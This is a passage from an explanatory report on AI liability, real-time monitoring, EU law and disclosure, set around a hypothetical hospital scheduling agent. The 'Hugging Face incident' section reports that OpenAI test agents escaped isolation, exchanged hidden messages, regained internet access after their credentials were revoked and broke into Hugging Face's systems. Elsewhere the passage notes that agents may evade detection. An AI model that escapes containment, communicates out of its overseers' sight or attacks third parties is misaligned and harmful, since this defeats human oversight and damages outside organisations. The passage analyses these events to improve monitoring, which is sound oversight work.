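*Acting with AI* (2026) puts less weight on the description, because it treats foreseeability as one of several considerations, including control, authorisation and reliance. If a court took this approach, the hospital's decision to let the agent move emergency patients without approval could count against it, whether or not the hospital foresaw this particular move.

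### Selbst on errors that users cannot recognise

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that people injured through AI will regularly lose negligence cases. He is mainly concerned with tools that advise a professional, such as a doctor. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts hold people negligent only for harm they could have avoided by taking more care.
2. Professionals use AI tools because the tools find patterns that people cannot see.
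3. A professional therefore often cannot tell a tool's mistake from a discovery.
4. If she could not have recognised the mistake, more care would not have avoided the harm.

The third premise is true of some tools but not others. No pathologist could have judged C-Path's finding about the tissue around tumours by looking at one slide. By contrast, a theatre manager who reads that an urgent cardiac patient has been moved to tomorrow can see at once that something may be wrong, but it is hard for her to find that change among several hundred.

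The fourth premise concerns only the moment of use. The hospital had already bought the agent, decided how much to test it, and let it act alone on emergencies. A jury can judge all those choices without asking whether anyone could have recognised the mistake on Monday morning.

But some injured patients will go uncompensated even when the hospital is careful. Suppose the hospital tests the agent thoroughly, adds every precaution worth its cost, and ends up with fewer errors than its human schedulers made. Patients injured by the remaining errors get nothing, because the hospital took reasonable care. Selbst describes such errors as statistical certainties embedded in the technology. AI could therefore reduce injuries while making it harder for the remaining victims to get compensation.

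With most new technologies, courts gradually learn what reasonable care involves. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies are secretive, the technology changes fast, and what counts as careful use depends on the setting. He thinks legislation should at least require AI that people can interpret, though other kinds of regulation may work better. He is also wary of shifting all liability to manufacturers, because professionals could then escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer".

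### Abungu on developers' choices

Abungu is more concerned with the companies that develop agents. He argues that an agent's opacity and autonomy result from its developers' choices. Engineers always leave some things out when they define a system. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers similarly choose large neural networks over simpler models that people could understand, because the large ones perform better. They also choose to specify a goal and let the model find its own way to reach it. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered.

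Abungu therefore proposes that judges relax the foreseeability test at the duty stage, but only for personal injury claims against developers. They would treat any such injury as foreseeable to the developer if it came from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of an AI agent. The cardiac patient's family would then reach a jury without showing that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error, though they would still have to prove breach and proximate cause.

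The claim about choice is convincing for autonomy, since the software firm chose to let its agent reschedule patients without approval. It is less convincing for opacity, because a simple decision tree cannot read referral letters, and the realistic alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent. Choosing the opaque agent may even be the careful decision if it makes fewer dangerous errors than a transparent one. But a firm that knowingly sells a system it cannot fully predict can hardly claim to be surprised when it sometimes makes mistakes, and this is enough to support a duty of care.

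Developers could reply that the whole industry builds AI this way, but Abungu answers that American courts have often found an industry's customs careless. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a harder objection, that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu partly agrees, but he thinks that compensation matters too and that the threat of liability may push developers towards more transparent models.

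He also considers the objection that his proposal would discourage innovation. He answers that the proposal covers a small share of AI uses, and that careful developers can still defend themselves at the later stages. They would have to pay for that defence, though, and some would probably settle weak claims to avoid a trial. These costs would burden a small software firm more than a large AI company.

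### Rane on the incentive not to look

Negligence law can discourage testing. If the software firm tests its agent and finds that out-of-date codes mislead it, the test report becomes evidence that the firm foresaw the danger. Without a test, a jury can still consider what the firm should have known, but the family would have to show what a test would have found. This adds to the incentive Rane describes not to look for dangers.

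Rane notes that courts already have ways to deal with unequal knowledge. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a defendant that controlled the thing that caused an injury may have to rebut a presumption of fault. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. Developers could defend themselves by rebutting this presumption, either by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour or with independent tests on a representative sample of its actual uses.

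A court would find it hard to decide how much testing is enough. It would have to be careful with large test counts, since even 3,000 error-free tests of the hospital's agent would not rule out one serious error a day. The software firm also needs data from the hospitals that use its product to test a representative sample of uses.

Rane's account of the litigation over Tesla's Autopilot suggests that juries can sometimes see through attempts to shift blame. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and prevented the fatal crash. The jury did not accept that this cleared the company, but it assigned most of the fault to the driver.

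### Systems theory and smaller refinements

Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) applies systems theory, which is also the basis of STPA, to foreseeability, reasonable care and causal responsibility across the AI supply chain. In the hospital, this would mean looking for missing controls, such as someone to update codes on a Sunday. If the hospital and the software firm could have found such gaps by drawing a diagram, their failure to close them may be negligent even though nobody foresaw the chain of events. However, a diagram can implicate almost everyone, and it does not show how a court should divide the damages.

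In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser also urges lawyers to use existing laws, including consumer, privacy and anti-discrimination law. He concedes that, ideally, individuals should not have to bear the cost and stress of suing to make AI companies behave responsibly.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law needs only targeted refinements. As Abungu summarises him, a court can find a developer or user liable as long as the category of harm was foreseeable. He disagrees with Selbst less than it seems, because the family would still have to show that someone was careless, and Selbst expects many claimants to fail at that step.

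One of Herbosch's refinements is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants because, as Selbst explains, American manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, so they must pay even if they were careful. The standard example is an exploding soda bottle. For a design defect, by contrast, the claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

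Suppose the model that learned operation times only from adults badly underestimates the time a newborn needs. If the developer had specified data on patients of all ages but failed to collect it, comparing the product with its blueprint would reveal the defect. If the developer had planned to use only adults, the fault looks more like a design defect. The refinement would not help the cardiac patient's family in either case, because the hospital had the wrong code for him.

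*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on why the AI failed and having developers keep records of how they built the system. Good records could show whether the agent received an out-of-date code or misread a correct one, which would help a court decide whether the hospital or the software firm is liable. They would help less when the cause lies in a model's billions of parameters.

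### Liability without fault

Strict liability would compensate patients even when the hospital that injured them had been careful. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that it still depends on foreseeability, because it falls on people who create a danger they can control, and nobody can control a danger they cannot recognise. In common-law countries, they write, the claimant must show that the defendant could foresee at least the type of harm. But "type of harm" is broad, and a patient's death after a delayed operation is easily a foreseeable type. The gap they identify therefore seems to exist only for new types of harm.

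The usual objection to strict liability, that it discourages useful products, is stronger when the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. An agent that shortens waiting lists helps patients far more than it helps the firm that sells it, so the firm might withdraw the agent if it had to pay for all the harm, even if the agent did more good than harm. The objection is weaker when the buyer receives the benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital's agent still causes an average of €100 of harm a day after every worthwhile precaution. Strict liability would add €36,500 a year to its cost. The hospital should still buy the agent if it saves the hospital more than that; otherwise, the hospital was profiting only because patients bore part of the cost.

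A second objection is that insurers may be unable to cover the risk, because they can handle unforeseen individual accidents much more easily than failures that happen everywhere at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs €5 million. Claims average €5 million a year. If the failures are independent, €20 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the hospitals use the same model and always fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €500 million in the other.

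### Compensation funds

Some countries have replaced lawsuits over certain accidents, such as injuries at work, with no-fault insurance. Victims get paid quickly because nobody has to investigate who was to blame. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that these schemes encourage carelessness and usually pay only part of the loss. Compensation funds, such as those set up after the 9/11 attacks and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, let victims choose to sue instead. Erdélyi and Erdélyi draw on the work of Tracy Pearl, who proposed a fund for people injured by driverless cars in the United States. Buyers and sellers of the cars would pay for it through a tax, and victims who accepted its money would give up the right to sue.

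Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a scheme closer to those that protect bank deposits. AI companies would have to pay into a fund for their sector in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. The fund would compensate people who would probably lose in court because the harm was unforeseeable, or for whom suing would cost too much. The cardiac patient's family could apply to the health-care fund without proving whose mistake killed him.

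A compensation fund would be faster and more certain than a lawsuit, but contributions would be hard to set. Charging riskier companies more requires an estimate of how much unforeseen harm each company will cause. If every company pays the same, careful ones subsidise careless ones. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think an AI crisis large enough to drain such a fund is unlikely, so they see no need to collect extra money afterwards. That was more plausible in 2020 than it is now, when many organisations depend on a few models. A fund with €20 million would face the same €500 million bill as the insurer.

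### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and gives victims no right to compensation. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk AI systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI.

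The definition is fairly demanding. If surgeons inflate urgency codes to get their patients treated sooner, the software firm cannot dismiss this as the hospital's problem, because people predictably try to beat a queue. The firm should also consider what happens when its agent exchanges messages with an ambulance service's agent. But the Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" itself, so providers and regulators can still argue about how precisely to describe a risk. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. (It also makes providers consider what they learn from monitoring after release.)

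These duties do not apply yet. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as many medical devices. The hospital's agent may fall under either date or neither. The Act's list includes the triage of emergency patients, but ordinary appointment scheduling probably does not count as high-risk.

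In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove negligence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

In 2024, however, the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace its rules on defective products. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The cardiac patient's family could therefore claim against the software firm as the manufacturer, and against the AI company if the model it supplied was defective. They would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not negligence. If a clerk or nurse had also made a mistake, that would not reduce what the firm owed them.

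A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If the agent gradually learned to delay one ward's patients, the firm could not simply say that the product was safe when it was sold.

The directive retains a state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the firm knew, so a firm that skipped 100 hours of testing cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defect itself, such as the agent's tendency to trust old codes, must have been undiscoverable. It is not enough to show that nobody could have predicted which patient the agent would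 postpone.

The defence also becomes harder to use over time if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates, because knowledge gained during that period counts. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modifies the agent without the firm's involvement may become liable as a manufacturer.

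Several presumptions help claimants who cannot examine how a product works. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The firm can rebut all of these presumptions. For roughly the first year, the family cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those duties start later.

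EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and people in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights. Countries have little freedom to change the rules, but they can restrict the state-of-the-art defence. Finland and Luxembourg had already excluded it under the old directive, and a country can keep such an exclusion or introduce a new one for specific types of product. A software firm could therefore have this defence in one country but not in another.

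The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so people cannot use it to claim compensation when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan or accuses them of fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

False accusations of fraud brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Over many years, the tax authority's benefits office had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. One of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk and selected some for staff to check. Case officers, ministers and judges could each easily feel that the model or someone else had made the decision.

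In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported after an investigation that the office's model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The regulator concluded these practices were unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

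Officials may not have been able to foresee which applications the model would select. But the people who decided to give it information on nationality could have foreseen that it might use this to rate foreign applicants as riskier. They could also have checked by comparing the scores of Dutch and foreign applicants.

Officials, not the model, set the repayments. They demanded back a full year's benefits over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, because they read the law as all or nothing, and the courts agreed. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts. Its account gives little support to the idea that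 an unpredictable model caused the scandal.

The benefits office also received clear warnings in 2017. In March one of its lawyers wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. In August the National Ombudsman published a report on more than 200 of these families and also called for compensation. The claim that the harm was unforeseeable is therefore much weaker after 2017 than for the first cases, although even in the first cases officials could have worked out what having to repay a full year's benefits would do to a low-income family. The highest administrative court did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

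## Monitoring AI systems while they operate

Organisations monitor AI systems so that warnings like those in the Dutch childcare benefits case come early enough for somebody to prevent most of the harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use, which includes both continuous measurement and an occasional survey of nurses. Monitoring suits failures that people cannot foresee individually. A hospital does not need to predict which patient its scheduling agent will wrongly postpone if staff notice the postponement in time to reverse it.

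### What real-time monitoring requires

To catch a wrong decision in time, the hospital needs five things:

- A signal, which is something measurable that changes when the agent goes wrong, such as the number of urgent patients it postpones.
- A baseline, which is the normal level of that signal.
- A threshold, which is the level at which somebody has to act.
- A responder, who is on duty and knows what to do about an alarm.
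- The power to stop the system, or at least to reverse its decision.

How fast "real time" has to be depends on how soon the harm happens. Suppose that at eight o'clock the agent gives the cardiac patient's theatre to someone whose operation starts at nine. If the alarm takes 10 minutes to appear and 20 to reach the theatre manager, and she needs 15 to investigate, she has 15 minutes left to give the theatre back to the cardiac patient. For a knee operation that the agent has postponed by two weeks, a daily report is fast enough. In the share crash of 2010, prices moved so quickly that only an automatic halt could help.

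The baseline is often missing because nobody counted errors before the AI system was introduced. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should expect an AI system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. That threshold is sensible for the hospital only if it knows how often its human schedulers made mistakes. If it doesn't, it can use the agent's early performance as a baseline, perhaps starting with a few theatres, but it then risks treating poor early performance as normal.

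Being able to stop an AI system also requires having another way to do its work. After a year or two with the agent, few of the hospital's staff may remember how to schedule by hand, so the theatre manager may hesitate to switch it off.

### NIST's six categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that divides monitoring into six categories. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

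| Category | What it measures | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do urgent patients get a theatre on time? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Do bed counts reach the agent without delay? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Does the manager really check the changes she accepts? |
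| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Could an outsider alter urgency codes? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Does the hospital keep the logs that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Do some groups of patients wait longer than others? |

The categories come from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report more than 250 participants, although their figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. Participants included federal officials, academics, AI developers and firms that use AI. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks and passages from the papers by category and type of problem. The resulting catalogue shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how common or serious each difficulty is. The papers date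 from June 2025 or earlier, so they do not cover the newest agents.

Many of the difficulties concern the five parts of a monitoring system. Participants asked how to establish a baseline, and how far performance may deviate from it before somebody has to act. The correct answers needed to reveal errors may arrive late, be expensive to obtain or not exist. One participant found it unclear what an organisation would do after detecting an anomaly. Human reviewers may not keep pace as a system gains users. Logs are often scattered. In the hospital, the agent's log would show that it postponed the cardiac patient and the ward's records would show that he had got worse, but an alarm would need both. Capable agents may also act to avoid detection.

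Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. If so, that matters for the hospital, where the main safeguard is the theatre manager's attention.

### The cumulative sum

Suppose the hospital has a signal and a baseline. Its agent makes about ten minor errors a day, such as booking two patients into one recovery bed, and staff record each error on the day it happens. The cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, can show whether that rate has risen:

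S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of errors on day t, and k is an allowance that the hospital subtracts every day. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The hospital usually sets k about halfway between the error rate it accepts and the rate it wants to detect. For example, to detect a rise from 10 errors a day to 20, it might set k at 15 and h at 20.

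On a normal day, ten errors minus the allowance of 15 would lower the sum by five, so it stays at or near zero. If the rate rises to 20, the sum grows by an average of five a day:

| Days since the rise | Expected S | Extra errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 |

On day four the sum only equals the threshold, so the hospital should expect the alarm on day five, after 50 extra errors. Real counts fluctuate, so the alarm may come somewhat earlier or later.

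The method is most useful for detecting modest rises that don't show in a single day's count. Even at the old rate, the hospital would have a day with 17 or more errors about once every five weeks by chance, so one such day is weak evidence of a rise. But if the average rises to 17, the sum grows by about two a day and the alarm comes within about 11 days. A rise to 14 is harder to catch because it stays below the allowance, so only a chance run of high counts would trigger the alarm, after roughly 200 days and 800 extra errors.

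Lowering h to 10 would bring the first alarm forward from day five to day three. If the counts varied at random around ten, false alarms would still be decades apart, so a threshold of 20 is higher than it needs to be. In practice the count also rises for harmless reasons, such as a busy winter, so false alarms would be more frequent. The hospital could adjust its baseline for the season, but if it recalculates the baseline every month from recent data, it may treat slow drift as normal.

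### When errors come to light late

Some errors take weeks to discover. Suppose staff learn of the agent's minor errors only at a follow-up appointment three weeks later. The hospital can still use the cumulative sum, but it will not have the figures for day five until day 26. By then the agent will have made 260 extra errors instead of 50. Lowering the threshold to 10 would save only two of the 26 days.

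If the delay varies from patient to patient, recent weeks will also look better than they were, because some of the errors made in those weeks have not been found yet. A manager who compares this month with last month may wrongly conclude that performance has improved.

The hospital can look for a quicker substitute, such as how often the theatre manager reverses the agent's decisions. But if she gets tired and checks less, reversals fall and the agent seems to improve. Participants in the NIST workshops raised a related problem, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the hospital's contract penalises the software firm for frequent reversals, the firm has a reason to make reversing harder. The hospital would need to check regularly whether reversals still rise and fall with the errors that emerge weeks later.

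### False alarms

An error count shows whether the agent has got worse, usually too late for the patients in the count. To protect a particular patient, the hospital needs a monitor that examines each decision and flags the dangerous ones. Suppose it buys one that catches 95% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. With one serious error in 1,000 decisions, an average day produces:

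real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

share of alarms that are real: 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 8.7%

About one alarm in eleven or twelve is real. The low share comes mainly from the rarity of serious errors, and it falls further as the agent improves. The following table shows this and what happens at a larger scale, with two minutes of review for each alarm:

| | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
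|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions, one serious error | 0.95 | 10 | 8.7% | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions, errors ten times rarer | 0.095 | 10 | 0.9% | 20 minutes |
| 1 million decisions, 1,000 serious errors | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 365 hours |
| The same, with a second automated check | 903 | 100 | 90% | 33 hours |

The hospital can spare 22 minutes a day, which is far less time than it would need to review all 1,000 decisions. But a manager who keeps finding false alarms might start to dismiss alarms in general, as nurses may with sepsis alerts.

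A large bank or online platform that makes a million decisions a day would need about 46 people working eight-hour shifts to look at the alarms, so it has to automate most of the review. In the last row of the table, a second monitor with the same accuracy checks everything the first one flags, and people see only what both have flagged. This removes 99% of the false alarms but raises the number of missed serious errors from 50 to about 98 a day.

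The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same language model, the second will tend to repeat the first one's false alarms, and people will still have thousands to review. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human checks as an open question.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August, give the following sequence:

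| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
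| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought the service down and triggered another alert | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
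| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. But people at OpenAI had seen the first warning signs nearly eight weeks before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees. It acknowledges in its blog post that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but says in its technical report only that they could have.

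Outside investigators confirmed the scale of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI research organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who noticed what, and when, relies on OpenAI's own statements.

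On 27 June, OpenAI had a signal and people to respond to it who could presumably have stopped the run, but it seems to have lacked a clear threshold for doing so. The responders even found the message board, but they apparently had no rule that made unauthorized communication between agents a reason to stop.

OpenAI also had monitors that check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but by then the company knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

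OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run or approve a restart, and working towards automatic shutdown if nobody responds.

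Under the 30-minute rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The disruption depends on the number of false alarms. If only one severe alert in twelve is real and staff cannot clear the others in time, OpenAI will pause eleven harmless runs for each dangerous one. A research company can probably tolerate that, but a hospital would have to weigh such a rule against the harm from switching to a hand-made schedule mid-morning.

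### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

OpenAI set these rules for itself. The EU's AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, and it divides the work between providers and deployers.

Under Article 72, if the hospital's agent counted as high-risk, the software firm, as provider, would have to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks and follow a written plan. Rather than wait for complaints, the firm would have to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The hospital holds much of this data, but Article 72 does not require deployers to provide it.

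Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, ensure that the input data it controls are suitable, monitor the agent's operation and keep its logs. The duty on input data could well cover out-of-date urgency codes. Reed and colleagues note that most of these are duties of care, so the hospital must have a monitoring system but does not guarantee that the system will prevent harm.

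They consider absolute the duty in Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk only if the potential harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A hospital using an agent must still work out what level of harm that is. The Act therefore requires someone to respond and decide to stop the system, but leaves the threshold largely to the people who run it.

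Reed and colleagues also worry that compliance will become box-ticking, because a regulator can verify that monitoring took place without judging whether it does any good. A hospital with complete logs might pass such an inspection even if nobody is on duty at night to hear the alarm.

### Live access and AI supervisors

Regulators mostly learn of failures after they happen, from information that the organisation itself has selected and analysed. Reed and colleagues want reviewers to have real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, with clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the power to suspend a system. They think this is feasible only with automation. They cite the 2026 Mills Review, which examined AI's long-term effects on retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and recommended that the regulator develop its own AI agents to supervise firms.

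The Mills Review's main reason is that financial firms increasingly share models, cloud platforms and data. A change in one of these can affect many firms at once, and the effects may be invisible within any single firm. In an invented example, each of 100 banks upholds about ten complaints a week from customers it wrongly refused a loan. An update to a shared model then raises this to 12. No bank would notice, because its weekly count often varies by three or more. A regulator that added up the counts would see the total rise from about 1,000 to 1,200. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 60.

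This is a strong argument for pooling figures across firms, but a weaker one for live access to individual decisions. The regulator in the example needs only one number a week from each bank and could apply the cumulative sum to the total. Live access would help more with a fast failure, such as agents all starting to sell at once. It would also make the regulator partly responsible, since a bank could reasonably ask why a supervisor that was watching did not intervene. An AI supervisor built on the same model as the banks' agents might also miss the agents' errors. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the expertise to oversee such systems is scarce, and support the proposal with legal analysis rather than a trial.

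### The incentive not to look

An organisation that monitors its AI system creates evidence that can be used against it. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm can plausibly claim ignorance if it monitors minimally, but rigorous monitoring rules out that claim and obliges it to intervene. One finding can also have several legal consequences. If a financial regulator makes a bank check its lending system and the bank finds bias, it may have to suspend the system under Article 26(5) and may also have breached data protection law and the financial rules. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms will naturally prefer not to know about a problem when they would learn of it too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible.

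Rane describes the same incentive for testing before release, but it may be stronger during operation, because monitoring can reveal harm to real people. Outside investigations face a similar problem. METR says it was aware while writing its report on OpenAI that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

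A legal duty to monitor weakens the incentive not to look for failures, because not looking is itself a breach. But an organisation can easily satisfy this duty with a poor monitor. Regulators can also be more lenient with organisations that find and report their own failures. The UK's data protection regulator, in a policy that Reed and colleagues quote, promises to take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond. The two measures work best together, because leniency alone does little to motivate an organisation that would rather not know about its failures, and a duty alone encourages it to look where it expects to find nothing.

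Organisations also have their own reasons to monitor. A hospital that catches a rise in errors on day five instead of day 26 avoids 210 extra errors, some of which would have cost it money through wasted theatre time and longer stays. The incentive is weakest when the errors harm only other people, as when a bank's system wrongly refuses loans to people who never learn why.

### Watching staff and patients

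The agent's logs also contain information about people, including how long the theatre manager looked at each change before accepting it, which nurse updated a code late, and what each patient was waiting for. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous, because times and other details can still identify someone. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. They also report that some employees use AI tools on personal accounts, which an employer could monitor only by intruding much further on their privacy.

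Surveillance can also make the manager's reversals a less reliable signal. If she thinks executives will count them as inefficiency, she may accept changes that she would otherwise have questioned.

How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on the method. The cumulative sum needs only a daily total, with no names of nurses or patients. Individual records become necessary only after an alarm, when somebody has to find the cause, so the hospital could keep detailed logs locked until then and promise not to use them to assess staff. Locking the logs would not work for a monitor that examines every decision, because it has to read patients' data all the time. That intrusion is easier to justify for ten emergency cases a day than for every knee operation.

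### Harms without a signal

Monitoring can miss problems that nobody chose to measure. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Suppose the hospital's agent gradually gives later slots to patients who need an interpreter, because their operations tend to start late. Each decision looks reasonable and nobody records an error, so neither the cumulative sum nor the alarm for serious errors would detect the change. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern about incident reports, which may miss a harm that is spread across thousands of people and cannot be observed in any one of them.

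But monitoring can detect a harm that nobody described in advance. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June was for unusual network traffic, and it led responders to a message board that the company had never intended to exist. The hospital could watch broad outcomes, such as deaths, readmissions and waiting times for different groups of patients. Many kinds of failure affect these outcomes, including some that nobody has imagined, but the effects appear slowly and do not identify the cause.

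The hospital could also have a clinician read ten randomly chosen decisions a day without a checklist. If a new kind of harm affects 1% of decisions, a month's sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The clinician still has to recognise it, and she may not see a slightly later appointment for a patient who needs an interpreter as a harm until she sees several such cases together.

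## Disclosure to affected people, deployers and regulators

Monitoring results help only if they reach someone who can act on them, often someone outside the organisation that collected them. Before an AI system is used, its provider can tell the deployer about its known limits. When the system makes a decision, the deployer can tell the people affected and give them reasons. If an incident occurs, the provider or deployer can report it to a regulator so that others can avoid a repeat.

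### What the hospital learns before use

*Article 13* of the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions they can understand. The instructions must cover the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may reduce that accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people.

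Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent counts as high-risk. The most useful sentence in its instructions might be "The agent ranks patients by urgency code and does not read ward notes." A hospital that reads this before using the agent can have nurses recheck the codes every morning, require approval for emergencies, or buy a different product. An overall accuracy figure would be less useful because it doesn't suggest any precaution.

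Article 13 does not require anyone to inform the surgeons, so the hospital has to do it. A surgeon needs to know that the agent relies on urgency codes, how to change one, and whom to call. She also needs a message whenever the agent postpones one of her urgent patients. Messages about all 1,000 daily decisions would come to 25 a day for each of the 40 surgeons, who would probably stop reading them. Limiting messages to the ten daily decisions that concern emergencies would reduce that to about one every four days.

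### What the patient learns at the decision

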